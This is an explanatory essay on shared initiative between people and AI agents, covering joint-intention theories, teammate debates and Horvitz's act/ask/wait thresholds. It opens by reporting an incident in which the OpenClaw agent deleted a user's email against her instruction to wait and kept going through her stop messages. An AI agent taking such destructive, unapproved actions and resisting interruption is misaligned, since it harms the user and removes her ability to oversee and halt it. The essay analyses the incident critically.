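# Shared initiative between people and AI systems, and how each tells the other what it intends

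## What changes when an AI system can start actions itself

In mixed-initiative interaction, either a person or an AI system may take the initiative, which means starting an action, a question or a change of plan that the other did not request at that step. People do this in every conversation, and researchers have tried since at least the 1990s to let software do it too. The subject has become more important in practice with the spread of AI agents, which are systems, including robots, that can act in the world as well as produce answers. An agent may edit files, send messages or move objects while the person it works for is using the same ones. Each then needs a way to find out what the other is doing and will do next, and a way to change it.

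### An agent that deleted email

An accident in February 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties. Summer Yue, who directs research at Meta on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), was running an open-source agent called OpenClaw on a Mac mini. She could message it from her phone, and it could run commands on the computer, including ones that searched and changed her email. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, it was already archiving old messages from other accounts when she gave it another inbox. Her posts, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, show that she asked it to check that inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

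The agent did not wait. Yue's screenshot, as Willison describes it, shows one mail command after another, with the agent's comments attached. In one comment, the agent proposed a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Another was a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what was going on and whether it could describe what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands kept coming, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

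Two things had gone wrong. The first was that the agent acted at all, which Yue attributed to compaction. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the agent software replaces the older part with a summary. Her inbox was big enough to trigger this, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small "toy" inbox.

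The second fault was that her messages did not stop it. The likely reason is in OpenClaw's source code. Until that week, the program recognised a stop order only when the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit, interrupt. None of Yue's four messages matched, so the program treated them as ordinary conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026), documentation from January, the default setting held ordinary messages that arrived during a run until the run was over. If Yue had not changed that setting, her orders were waiting for the job they were meant to stop to finish.

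The developers soon expanded the list of stop phrases. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and the next release notes from OpenClaw (2026) added "do not do that". Neither text mentions Yue, but the three phrases repeat her orders in her own words, so the connection is hard to doubt. By November 2026, the default handling of new messages had also changed. According to the current version of OpenClaw's *Command queue*, a new message reaches the running agent between steps, once any command in progress has finished.

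Afterwards Yue reminded the agent that she had told it to do nothing without her approval, and asked whether it remembered. "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," it replied, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. It admitted to having trashed and archived hundreds of emails, apologised, and said it had written a hard rule into its memory file to show the plan and get explicit approval before executing. The confession is poor evidence of why the agent deleted the emails. Yue had just restated the rule in her question, and a language model can produce an apology from such a prompt whether or not the rule was in its context during the deletion.

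### Answering and acting

If Yue had described the same inbox to a chatbot with no access to her mail, it might have produced a terrible list of things to delete. The worst entries would only have irritated her briefly, because nothing in the inbox would have changed until she changed it. A person who has to carry out every suggestion herself has a chance to catch each error, at her own pace. An agent removes that check unless somebody restores it, which Yue tried to do with a one-sentence instruction.

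Delay also matters in a new way, because a wrong action can become the starting point for the next one, whereas a wrong answer gets no worse while it waits. The person is always responding to a situation that has already changed. Yue's "Do not do that" referred to a command that had quite possibly finished by the time she sent the message. If she had started rescuing emails by hand from her phone, the agent would have been sorting a mailbox that she was also rearranging, with no information about why it was changing.

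Researchers in human-computer interaction argued over whether such software was desirable well before it could do much. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the best-known exchange, a pair of debates between Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects and act on them in rapid, small, reversible steps, with feedback within a tenth of a second. He cared most that users take responsibility for what they did with a system, and he thought they would if they could see and predict what it did. Maes thought that software would have to take initiative because the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, most users were no longer trained professionals, and they had too many things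 to keep track of. She would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for repairs; she wanted somebody else to do it. One of her group's agents, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods on their owners' behalf. The owner of a CD might tell it to ask $12, go no lower than $9 and finish within two months, and the agent did the haggling.

Maes and Shneiderman ended closer together than they began. Maes insisted that agents should complement direct manipulation, not replace it, and that users must understand what an agent does and what its limits are, and must never feel out of control. Shneiderman said he might have written that slide himself. He conceded "half a point" to adaptive software, as long as it adapts out of sight, like the engine control in a car, and users can still predict what the software will do. Eric Horvitz, of Microsoft Research, later built a scheduling assistant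 on the same compromise, combining automated services with direct manipulation.

Yue's agent failed both of Maes's conditions, and the case again raised Shneiderman's worry about responsibility. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California discussed the case at the Mobile World Congress in March 2026. She asked how anyone can delegate to such systems and still hold somebody to account when a company can reply that the algorithm did it.

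### What joint activity requires

The 1997 debate was mostly about who should be in control. It left open what two parties need from each other when both are working. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), a group of human-factors researchers, addressed that question in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* by looking at how people work together. They took the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of conversation and tested it against relay races, driving in traffic and the coaching of football teams. They define joint activity as a set of actions by two or more parties who coordinate with each other towards goals they have agreed to serve. What each party does must depend on what the other does, so two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not playing a duet. Yue had set up a joint activity by this standard, because the deletions depended on her answer and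 her answer depended on the agent's suggestions, though it would have been delegation without the clause about waiting.

Such work depends first on an agreement to do it together, which Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. It is usually tacit and needs constant renewal. Each party accepts that it will sometimes put its own short-term goals second, repair misunderstandings when it notices them, and give notice before dropping out. (Theories of joint commitment, a goal that two parties share and may not abandon without telling each other, express that last duty in formal logic.) Yue had stated her terms explicitly, but the agent stopped keeping them without giving notice. If her diagnosis is right, it could not have given notice, because nothing in its working text marked them as terms any longer. Klein and colleagues doubted that any machine foreseeable at the time could enter fully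 into the kind of compact that people make, and the email case supports that doubt.

Predictability is how well one party can foresee what the other will do. People plan their own actions around what they expect their partner to do, including how long a step will take and how hard it will be. Yue based her expectations on weeks of good behaviour on the toy inbox, much as people learn to rely on a colleague. That record misled her because the only difference, the volume of mail, determined whether the system retained the instruction.

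Partners must also be able to redirect each other. Directability is how easily one party can change what the other is doing while it is doing it, and it matters most when conditions change mid-task. Poor directability was the clearest failure of the evening. Killing the processes did work, but it is a crude form of direction because it ends the job instead of changing its course.

Common ground, the last of the four, consists of the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and know they share. It includes what they brought to the task, what has happened since, and the present state of the work. A relay runner can shout "stick" and the runner ahead will reach back for the baton, because both know the routine. Klein and colleagues treat common ground as something the parties continually build and lose. It erodes as each party sees different things and interprets them differently,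 however much they document.

In the email case, common ground failed first and caused the rest to fail. This failure fits a pattern that Klein and colleagues saw so often that they named it the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. One party wrongly believes that the other knows something. The other doesn't know that it should know it, so it never asks, and the first party takes the lack of questions as confirmation. Yue believed that the agent still had her instruction, but the agent had lost it and had no record that anything was missing. She took its silence for compliance until the deletions started.

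Observability is how well one party can see what the other is doing and what state it is in, and Klein and colleagues count it among the supports of common ground. Yue had a fair amount of it, since she saw the commands scroll past in the chat and sent her first message while they were running. But she could see only the agent's actions, not its state. If the agent had reported that it had just summarised its history, and listed the standing instructions it had kept, she might have noticed what was missing before it mattered.

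### Why the signals have to run both ways

Showing people more of what an agent is doing would solve only half of the problem. Yue could read the agent's commands but could not interrupt it. Each side also has information that the other lacks. The agent has a record of what it has moved and what it plans to move next, while the person knows which emails matter and what she meant by her request. Both are acting on the same inbox, so when either misunderstands the other, emails get mishandled.

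Both sides can speak and still misunderstand each other. Klein and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which researchers gave an airline crew a fuel leak in one wing. The crew suspected a faulty gauge. A real leak would make that wing lighter and the aircraft harder to handle, so the captain asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. He said no, and the crew took another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real. Watching the tape later, the first officer explained that the aircraft had been handling badly, but he had said no because he was managing to hold it level and assumed the others already knew about the leak.

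Clark's "joint action ladder" helps to locate such failures. For a message to succeed, the receiver has to attend to it, perceive what it contains, understand it, and act on it. Evidence of one step supports the steps before it, since someone who acts on a message has presumably read it, but not the steps after it. A sender who knows that a message has arrived therefore cannot conclude that anyone understood it. OpenClaw's design in early 2026 made that mistake easy. According to its January documentation, OpenClaw showed its typing indicator as soon as a message joined the queue, so that users would not notice the wait. A user in Yue's position could see an apparent sign of attention while her message was still waiting for the model to process it. If OpenClaw had reported which step her message had reached ("received, will read after this run"), she would have gone to the Mac mini three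 minutes sooner.

An agent has to understand a person's messages as well as receive them. Any human assistant would have taken "Do not do that" as an order to stop, but OpenClaw compared it with a short list of permitted words. A longer list catches more phrasings and is a sensible emergency measure because it does not depend on the model's judgement, but the person still has to guess which words count.

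The same researchers suspected that an agent that adapts to its partner's habits could need more of all this, rather than less. People readily hand tasks to simple mechanisms whose workings they can see, but hesitate with complex ones. An adaptive agent changes its behaviour for reasons its partner may not know about, so past experience becomes a weaker guide. The partner then has reason to stop adapting in return, because the two adjustments can work against each other. Suppose an email agent stops proposing newsletters for deletion because it notices that its owner clears them out herself. In the same week, she stops clearing them out because the agent has been proposing them. The newsletters pile up while each leaves them to the other. The researchers offered this as a conjecture and reported no experiment that measured it.

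Their remedy for unpredictable agents was to let people set explicit limits that hold whether or not the agent cooperates. Yue's instruction was a weaker limit because it was part of the text that the agent had to summarise. If her mail account had required her to approve deletions, that limit would have survived any compaction, although approval and interruption cause problems of their own. The rule that the agent wrote into its memory file that evening is also text, so it works only if the agent reads and follows it.

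## What acting together obliges each party to tell the other

Partners who keep the Basic Compact, which Klein and colleagues described in 2004, give notice before they drop out. In a 1990 conference paper, *On Acting Together*, the computer scientists Levesque, Cohen and Nunes had already tried to show that such a duty follows from the idea of doing something together, using the example of two drivers in a convoy.

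### Two cars on the way home

Driver A leads, and driver B follows until he knows his way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and each knows this about the other. Two rival theories of the period treated such an arrangement as a joint intention. It involves more than ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate through signs and rules without caring where anyone else is going.

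Suppose A realises that he doesn't know where B lives after all. A rational driver gives up a goal he believes he cannot reach, so A stops intending to lead, and the arrangement doesn't prevent him from speeding off and leaving B behind, confused. Or suppose B reaches a street he recognises. He thinks the convoy has served its purpose, so he can pull over to enjoy the scenery, regardless of what A thinks.

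Considerate drivers would have the same trouble, because knowing that the other could have made a private discovery is enough to cause it. When A takes an unexpected turn, B may conclude that A can no longer lead him and make other plans for getting home. When B stops because of engine trouble, A may conclude that B knows the way, and drive on. Even if A would wait, B may not know that, so he may keep driving a failing car for fear that A will think he knows the way. Each driver can keep guessing about the other's guesses to any depth, and the convoy can break up at every level.

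In a successful convoy, driver A signals when it is time to start, and driver B signals once he knows his way. Until B signals, A keeps assuming that B is behind him. The drivers could agree on these rules beforehand, but Levesque and colleagues wanted a definition of joint commitment that would imply the rules without any such agreement.

### Commitment for one and for two

They wrote their definitions in a logic of belief, goals and time. BEL(x, p) means that x believes p, and GOAL(x, p) means that x has p as a goal. ◇p means that p is true now or will be later, and □¬p means that p is false now and always will be. UNTIL(a, b) means that b stays true until a becomes true. MB(x, y, p) stands for mutual belief, in which x and y both believe p, both believe that the other believes it, and so on without end.

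A single person's commitment is a persistent goal:

PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), GOAL(x, ◇p))

In words, x believes that p is not yet true and wants it to become true. He keeps wanting this until he believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q, his reason for wanting it, no longer holds. Levesque and colleagues call such a person fanatically committed, since he may not give up merely because he has lost interest.

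The natural way to extend this to two people is to treat the pair as one person and replace belief with mutual belief in the definition. The pair would then need a mutual goal, MG(x, y, p), which is the mutual belief that each has ◇p as a goal. This goal would have to last until they mutually believed that p was true, impossible, or no longer worth pursuing.

Henry Kautz, another AI researcher, noticed that this definition fails. If A privately learns that p is impossible, he must drop the goal, because the logic doesn't let anyone keep a goal he believes is impossible. The mutual goal then ends. But the definition requires it to last until the drivers mutually believe something about the fate of p, and B has heard nothing yet. Because this requirement covers the whole future, two people were never jointly committed, by this definition, if one of them later discovers that p is impossible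 before the other does.

Ending the commitment as soon as mutual belief lapses would be no better, because any doubt on either side would then dissolve the agreement, and doubt was what broke up the convoy. A person acting alone doesn't have this problem, since he can drop a goal once he finds out it is hopeless, but when only one member of a pair finds out, the pair as a whole still doesn't know enough to stop.

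The repair is to ask for something weaker to persist. Levesque and colleagues define x's weak goal, relative to a partner y, as follows:

WG(x, y, p) = [¬BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p)] ∨ [BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, p))] ∨ [BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p))]

Someone with a weak goal may still be pursuing p in the ordinary way. Otherwise he believes that p is already true, or that it never will be, and in either case he wants this to become a mutual belief. The joint persistent goal, which is the formal version of a joint commitment, is then:

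JPG(x, y, p, q) = MB(x, y, ¬p) ∧ MG(x, y, p) ∧ UNTIL(MB(x, y, p) ∨ MB(x, y, □¬p) ∨ MB(x, y, ¬q), WMG(x, y, p))

A weak mutual goal (WMG) is the mutual belief that each party has the weak goal towards the other. Both parties start out wanting p outright, but only the weak goals have to last. Later, each party can assume only that the other is either still trying to achieve p or in the process of telling its partner why it isn't.

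### Where the duty to inform comes from

To derive the main result, suppose A and B have a joint persistent goal to achieve p, and A comes to believe that p is impossible while B is unaware of this. None of the mutual beliefs that would end the arrangement exists yet, so they still mutually believe that each has a weak goal. A therefore believes that he has a weak goal, and since the theory assumes that nobody is wrong about his own goals, he does have one.

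A weak goal can take three forms, and two of them are closed to him. He can't still be pursuing p, which he believes to be impossible, and he can't believe that p is true, because his beliefs are consistent. So he must want the two of them to believe mutually that p is impossible. As long as he does not change his mind about p, the same reasoning applies at every later moment until they do believe it. A goal that lasts until its holder has reached it is a persistent goal, so A has acquired a new commitment:

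PGOAL(A, MB(A, B, □¬p))

By the same argument, with "true" in place of "impossible", a party who privately learns that the joint action has succeeded is committed to making that mutually known. In the convoy, p is the whole action of A leading and B following until B knows his way. When B recognises his street, that action is complete, so he owes A a signal before he turns off.

Strictly speaking, the joint commitment has already ended by then, because it implies that each party is individually committed to p, and one of them no longer is. The duty to report remains, so the driver who has learned something may not leave without telling the other.

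Each party is committed to establishing a mutual belief, and sending a message is only the usual way to do so. If two people watch a download finish on the same screen, and each knows the other is watching, neither has anything to report. But a message that sits unread in a queue does not fulfill the commitment. Levesque and colleagues use this point to explain why contracts normally name concrete deliverables. A contract that only required one party to think about something would be strange, because the other party could never see that the thinking had happened.

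Each party must also keep working until the mutual belief exists, even if he suspects that his partner is about to bring bad news. Levesque and colleagues defend this seemingly wasteful rule because his partner is committed to rescuing him from a futile effort, and because projects would collapse for no reason if both stopped at the first suspicion. They compare the choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people both end up worse off if each plays safe. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, describe accepting some overhead in return for sharing the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

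People have this duty as much as their AI partners do. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug and then fixes it herself without telling the agent, it keeps working on a bug that no longer exists, quite possibly in the same file she changed.

A joint intention is a joint commitment to carry out an action, with the added condition that both parties mutually believe, from start to finish, that they are carrying it out. Levesque and colleagues use this condition to explain why people say "Ready" before lifting a piano together, signal to pass the turn, and say "uh-huh" to keep a shared belief from fading. Yue's agent did not meet the condition, because it was deleting email while she believed they were still drawing up a list. A rule about keeping both parties agreed on what they were doing would have produced a message, but a rule about reporting outcomes would not, since nobody had learned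 that the goal was complete or impossible.

### What the proof takes for granted

The result depends on some strong assumptions. Each party knows its own beliefs and goals perfectly. Its beliefs are consistent with one another, and its goals are consistent with its beliefs. Once it thinks that p is impossible, it never changes its mind. Communication always works eventually, so the two parties can reach a correct mutual belief about whatever either has learned.

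An agent can lose an instruction to compaction, as Yue's apparently did, without any sign of the loss, so perfect insight is a lot to expect of it.

The definition also doesn't fully cover a party who privately learns that the reason q no longer holds. It lists the loss of q among the things that can end a joint commitment, but no form of weak goal applies to this case, so he has to keep pursuing p until both parties know. It would be sensible for him to tell the other party, but the proof doesn't establish a commitment to do so. People who work with agents meet this case often, because users change their minds about what they want far more often than their goals become impossible.

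In *Group Intentions*, published the same year, Singh (1990) objected to the assumption about communication. He pointed out that mutual belief is unattainable wherever messages can get lost or take arbitrarily long to arrive. Suppose B flashes his headlights to tell A that he knows the way. A may have missed the flash, so B needs an acknowledgement, and A honks. But B may not have heard the horn, so A can't be sure that B knows that A knows. Every further signal leaves its sender with the same doubt, so no finite number of signals can produce the endless series of beliefs that the definition requires. Singh observed that, in practice, parties reach mutual belief only by convention, such as agreeing to treat one acknowledgement as enough.

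Singh went further and denied that a duty to inform is part of group intention. He called it a special convention that makes sense some of the time. A team of builders can intend to put the roof on after the walls, even though the crew that builds the walls may leave for another job without caring what happens to the roof. An army can intend to take a town even if some of its conscripts are pacifists. These are good counterexamples to a general theory of groups, but they are weaker against a theory of pairs. The wall crew can leave without telling anyone because somebody else is keeping track of the house, but when one person works with one agent, there is often nobody else to do that.

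### Plans with gaps in them

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus arrived at a less demanding duty. They wanted to explain joint work entirely by what individuals believe and intend, without adding a joint attitude. Their main example, in *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (1996), is a dinner for which Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and the two will make the dessert together.

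To have what the theory calls a SharedPlan, Kate and Dan must mutually believe in a recipe for the dinner, meaning a list of its parts and constraints, which may still have gaps. Each must intend that they make dinner and that the other succeed with his or her share. Kate also needs her own plan for the appetizer, Dan needs his own for the lasagna, and together they need a smaller SharedPlan for the dessert. Dan must know that Kate has a way to make her appetizer and can carry it out, but he does not need to know how she makes it.

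The theory relies on a distinction between intending to do something and intending that something be the case. Dan intends to make the lasagna, so he works out how and then cooks. He also intends that Kate be able to make her appetizer. Because of this second intention, he must not adopt plans that he knows would get in her way, and he must consider helping when she is in trouble, but he doesn't otherwise have to work on the appetizer.

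The need to communicate follows from these intentions, without a separate rule. Suppose Dan burns the lasagna and cannot make another. Dinner is now in doubt, but he still intends that he and Kate make it, and this intention leads him to consider anything he believes would help. If he thinks telling Kate would help, because she could suggest another main course, he tells her.

Conflicts over resources work the same way, provided somebody notices them. If Kate knows that Dan's lasagna needs the mushrooms her mushroom puffs would use up, she will raise the problem with him, but she won't notice it if she doesn't know his recipe. The partners could rule out every such clash only by working out all the ways the other might proceed, or by constantly sending each other full details of their plans. Grosz and Kraus thought neither was practical and left designers to weigh the harm of a clash against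 the effort of preventing it.

Because the plans start out incomplete, the partners also have to talk long before anything succeeds or fails. They need to settle who does what, and whoever takes on a part has to say enough for the other to believe they can do it. This stage often takes up most of the conversation with agents, but Levesque and colleagues said little about it because they assumed the parties already knew what they were going to do.

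The two theories differ most over a partner who wants to leave. If Dan decides that he would rather see a film, he is still bound by a joint persistent goal, because a change of preference is not a permitted ground for dropping it unless it amounts to the loss of q. Grosz and Kraus considered that too rigid. In their theory, Dan loses his intention that they make dinner, and with it his reason for telling Kate. He will tell her only if another intention gives him a reason, such as wanting her to cook with him again. They remark that some people explain themselves in such situations and some do not, and that "We can design computer agents to exhibit either behavior." This is plausible as a description of people, but when an agent is working on somebody's files, it leaves one of the cases that matter most to the designer's choice.

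Grosz narrowed the gap in later work with Hunsberger. *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* allows participants to change their intentions about the group's activity only in accordance with the group's decisions. If one person changes the plan to dinner at Martha's house while the other changes it to dinner at Larry's, they no longer have one plan. Each person can still decide alone how to do a task the group has assigned them. Under this rule, Yue's agent could have chosen how to search the inbox, but it would have needed her agreement to go from suggesting deletions to making them.

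Some early evidence suggests that the duty to inform is useful in working software. Jennings, a computer scientist, built a refined version of joint intentions theory into a system for managing the transport of electricity, then compared it with designs that had no explicit model of joint intention. Grosz and Kraus report that his results suggest programs waste less work when they tell each other that they cannot carry out an action they had committed to. Jennings also argued that, with the model, designers did not have to foresee every problem that might need a message. His experiments were about programs coordinating with other programs, so they did not test whether people would tire of reading the status reports.

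### What people can already see

Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, requires the least explicit communication. *Shared Cooperative Activity* (Bratman 1999, first published in 1992) starts from two people singing a duet. Each tries to respond to what the other intends and does, and each knows that the other is trying too. Guy Hoffman's course notes at MIT, *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (2003), list the three features Bratman finds in such cases: the participants respond to each other, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other in it.

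Their more detailed plans must also fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of two people who both intend that they paint the house, but one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple. They don't yet share an intention to paint it, and each has to be willing to adjust until both plans could succeed. Hoffman thought this idea especially useful once work is under way. Circumstances change, so partners must keep refitting their plans, which requires them to communicate and detect changes.

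*A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) gives a later and fuller version, using the example of two people travelling to Boston. Each intends that they travel together, and that this happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk of the car. Each also intends that their plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way. Each will keep the intention only as long as the other does. All of this is largely out in the open.

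"Out in the open" means that each partner can find out about it from evidence, so nobody has to announce what the other can already see. This resembles the point about the shared screen, but it applies to everything the partners intend, as well as to success and failure. Because each partner's intention must depend on the other's, both also have a practical reason to avoid looking as if they have given up. If A seems to have stopped trying, B may stop too, and the convoy will break up again.

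Bratman does not think any of this creates a duty. In a 2008 draft, *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, he writes that if one partner opts out without warning, the other may be justifiably surprised, but upsetting an expectation is not yet violating an entitlement. For example, two admirers of Ayn Rand can sing together after each has declared that there are "no obligations". He agrees that partners commonly do owe each other notice, but says the obligation then comes from ordinary morality: a promise, an assurance, or reliance that one has encouraged. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that leaving a shared activity or changing it significantly requires everyone's concurrence.

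A designer could take Bratman's side in this argument and still build in the duty, because an agent that answers "OK" when told to wait is clearly encouraging the person to rely on it. Bratman's account is harder to apply because he restricts it to small groups in which nobody has authority over anybody else, and excludes cases such as a school trip led by a teacher or an orchestra under a conductor. A person who gives an agent instructions is much closer to a conductor than to an equal partner.

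### Whether a machine can be a teammate

All three accounts describe parties that have goals and intentions, and the computer scientists who helped write them expected some of those parties to be machines. According to a footnote in the convoy paper, "he" should be read as "it" where the driver is a robot, and Grosz and Kraus offered their theory as a specification for building agents. Other researchers have objected that a machine cannot commit itself to anything, and have argued that designers should stop describing it as a partner.

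One of those critics, Clifford Nass, had helped to start the idea. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) found, in an experiment with 56 people at Stanford, that telling people they and a computer depended on each other was enough to make them affiliate with it as a team. Eleven years later, Nass and his student Victoria Groom concluded that "robots fail as teammates". They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people will find them untrustworthy and reject them from their teams. Calling a robot a teammate also implies that it can fill a human role, and encourages people to treat it as if it can.

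Ben Shneiderman, who defended direct manipulation in the 1997 debates, quotes their verdict approvingly in a book extract published as *Hitting the Books*. He thinks Nass's earlier work rested on the fallacy that designers should make robots social because many people respond to them socially. Other designs, he says, might perform better. He argues that those who give up the teammate idea are more likely to use what computers have and people lack, such as huge databases, superhuman sensors and displays dense with information.

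The usual reply is that the duty to inform is a pattern of behaviour, which engineers can build without settling what a machine is. For example, a program could keep a list of the tasks it has accepted. Whenever it finished one, or found that it couldn't, it would report this to the person, repeat the report until she acknowledged it, and only then close the task. This program would have no sense of self, but it would do better than either driver in the failed convoy. Singh's theory supports this reply, because he defined group intention by what an outside observer can see of a system's structure and behaviour, and he meant it to cover ant colonies.

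This reply seems right, but it leaves out what the person does in return. In the convoy theory, a driver may stop wondering about his partner because his partner is bound to tell him. Levesque and colleagues hold that if the partner is not bound in this way, there is no joint commitment, even if the driver thinks there is. The 1996 experiment suggests that a person could easily make this mistake, since a single sentence about depending on each other was enough to make people feel part of a team. Groom and Nass expected people to trust robots too little, but a person who treats an agent as a teammate before it reports reliably trusts it too much. She will stop checking and wait for news that may not come.

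The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, sided with the teammate view. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by one of their committees, argues that designing an AI system to work well as a teammate makes it more centred on its human users, because designers can draw on more than three decades of research into what makes teams effective. The definition of a human-AI team it quotes requires only that people and AI systems need to collaborate and coordinate to complete a task, and doesn't mention minds. The committee did not treat the members as equals. It judged at the time that AI would remain inadequate for operating on its own in many complex and novel situations, and that people would need to manage it carefully.

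The committee also admitted that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear" in such teams. A review of its report, *‘Human-AI Teaming’*, gives the example of soldiers who must secure a position and pilots who must first destroy a target there. If the enemy has already abandoned the target, both groups have to change their aims. The convoy theory handles a single goal that both parties could name, but here each group has its own goal. A pilot who sees that the target is empty has to know enough about the soldiers' task to realise that this matters to them. The committee therefore wanted reports to suit what team members need in a given situation.

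Researchers have not settled the matter since. *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, took up the question because recent successes in AI had revived it.

Grosz and Kraus had described a third possibility, contracting out, which is often overlooked when the choice is framed as tool or teammate. If Kate is having her car serviced and contracts out the oil change, the mechanic has to change the oil, but he need not intend that the rest of the service go well. He therefore has no reason of his own to mention a worn tyre. Much of what people now hand to agents looks like this kind of contract. If people want an agent to report problems outside its task, they or its designers have to ask for that explicitly, because the task itself doesn't require it.

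## How a system decides whether to act, ask or wait

A party to a joint commitment must tell its partner once it learns that their goal has been achieved or is hopeless. An agent usually has less evidence to guide it. It may see an email that might call for a meeting, or notice that a programmer has stopped typing, and it must decide whether to help, ask, or leave the person alone. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) turned this choice into a calculation. He built it into LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook, and researchers now run versions of the same calculation on language models.

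### Guessing what the user wants

LookOut analysed each message as the user opened it. If the text implied a meeting, LookOut could work out the date, open the calendar and fill in a draft appointment for the user to correct, save or discard. When it could not identify a day and time, it displayed the most likely week, because Horvitz preferred an assistant that does less but does it correctly. Even a wrong guess left the user near the right page of the calendar.

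LookOut first had to estimate how likely the user was to want the calendar for the message she was reading. Horvitz writes this probability as p(G|E), where G is the user's goal and E is the evidence, mainly the words of the message. He estimated it with a support vector machine, a statistical method that learns to separate two classes of examples. His initial training set held about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling and half not. LookOut then kept learning from its user by storing a message as relevant if she opened the calendar soon after reading it.

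### The threshold for acting

The probability doesn't settle the matter by itself, because the two possible mistakes rarely cost the same. Horvitz distinguishes four outcomes: the user either has the goal or doesn't, and the system either acts (A) or doesn't (¬A). He gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. For example, u(A,¬G) is the utility of acting when she doesn't want help. With p short for p(G|E), the expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

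eu(A) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

eu(¬A) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

If the service is any good, waiting is better at p = 0 and acting is better at p = 1. Somewhere in between, at a probability Horvitz calls p*, the two are equally good. Setting the two expressions equal and collecting terms gives

p* × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p*) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The bracket on the left is what the user gains from an action she wanted, and the bracket on the right is what she loses from one she didn't. Solving for p*:

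p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

The threshold for acting is the harm an unwanted action would do, divided by the sum of that harm and the good a wanted action would do. If the harm and the good are equal, the system should act whenever it is more than 50% sure the action is wanted. If the harm is nine times the good, it should act only when it is more than 90% sure.

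The following utilities are invented for illustration. The bottom row will be needed shortly.

| | User wants to schedule (G) | User does not (¬G) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System acts (A) | 1 | 0.1 |
| System waits (¬A) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| System asks (D) | 0.85 | 0.7 |

Acting gains 0.6 if the user wants it and loses 0.8 if she doesn't, so p* is 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57.

### Asking first

LookOut could also ask. In one mode an animated character appeared and offered to make an appointment, and the user could answer aloud with "sure" or "go away". Horvitz handles this by adding a third option, D for dialogue, with its own two utilities. A question usually annoys an uninterested user less than an unwanted action does, but it serves an interested user less well than simply going ahead. Asking therefore tends to be best in the middle of the range, and one threshold becomes two. The same algebra gives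 both:

From waiting to asking: [u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] + [u(D,G) − u(¬A,G)]) = 0.2/0.65 ≈ 0.31

From asking to acting: [u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(D,G)]) = 0.6/0.75 = 0.80

With these utilities, the system waits below about 0.31, asks up to 0.80 and acts above that.

Suppose the user is busy, so that a pointless question bothers her more and u(D,¬G) falls from 0.7 to 0.5. Asking is then best only at probabilities between about 0.47 and 0.73. If u(D,¬G) fell below 0.3, asking would never be best, and the single threshold of 0.57 would apply again.

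The busy user gets fewer questions but more actions she wasn't asked about, because the threshold for acting has dropped from 0.80 to 0.73. The lower threshold makes sense only if unwanted actions bother her no more than before. Horvitz expects them to bother her more the deeper she is in other work, and if u(A,¬G) falls by the same 0.2, the threshold returns to 0.80. If a designer raises only the penalty for questions, the assistant will act without asking more often when users are busy.

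Horvitz assigned the utility of asking directly. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate it from what the answer would change. Let V(b) be the expected utility of the best action given the agent's current beliefs b, and let b_y be its beliefs after hearing the answer y. A question is worth asking if

Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b) > c

where the sum runs over the possible answers and c is the cost of bothering the user. On this rule, an answer that could not change the action is worth nothing, however much uncertainty it removes. There is no point asking a traveller whether she prefers the aisle or the window if only middle seats are left.

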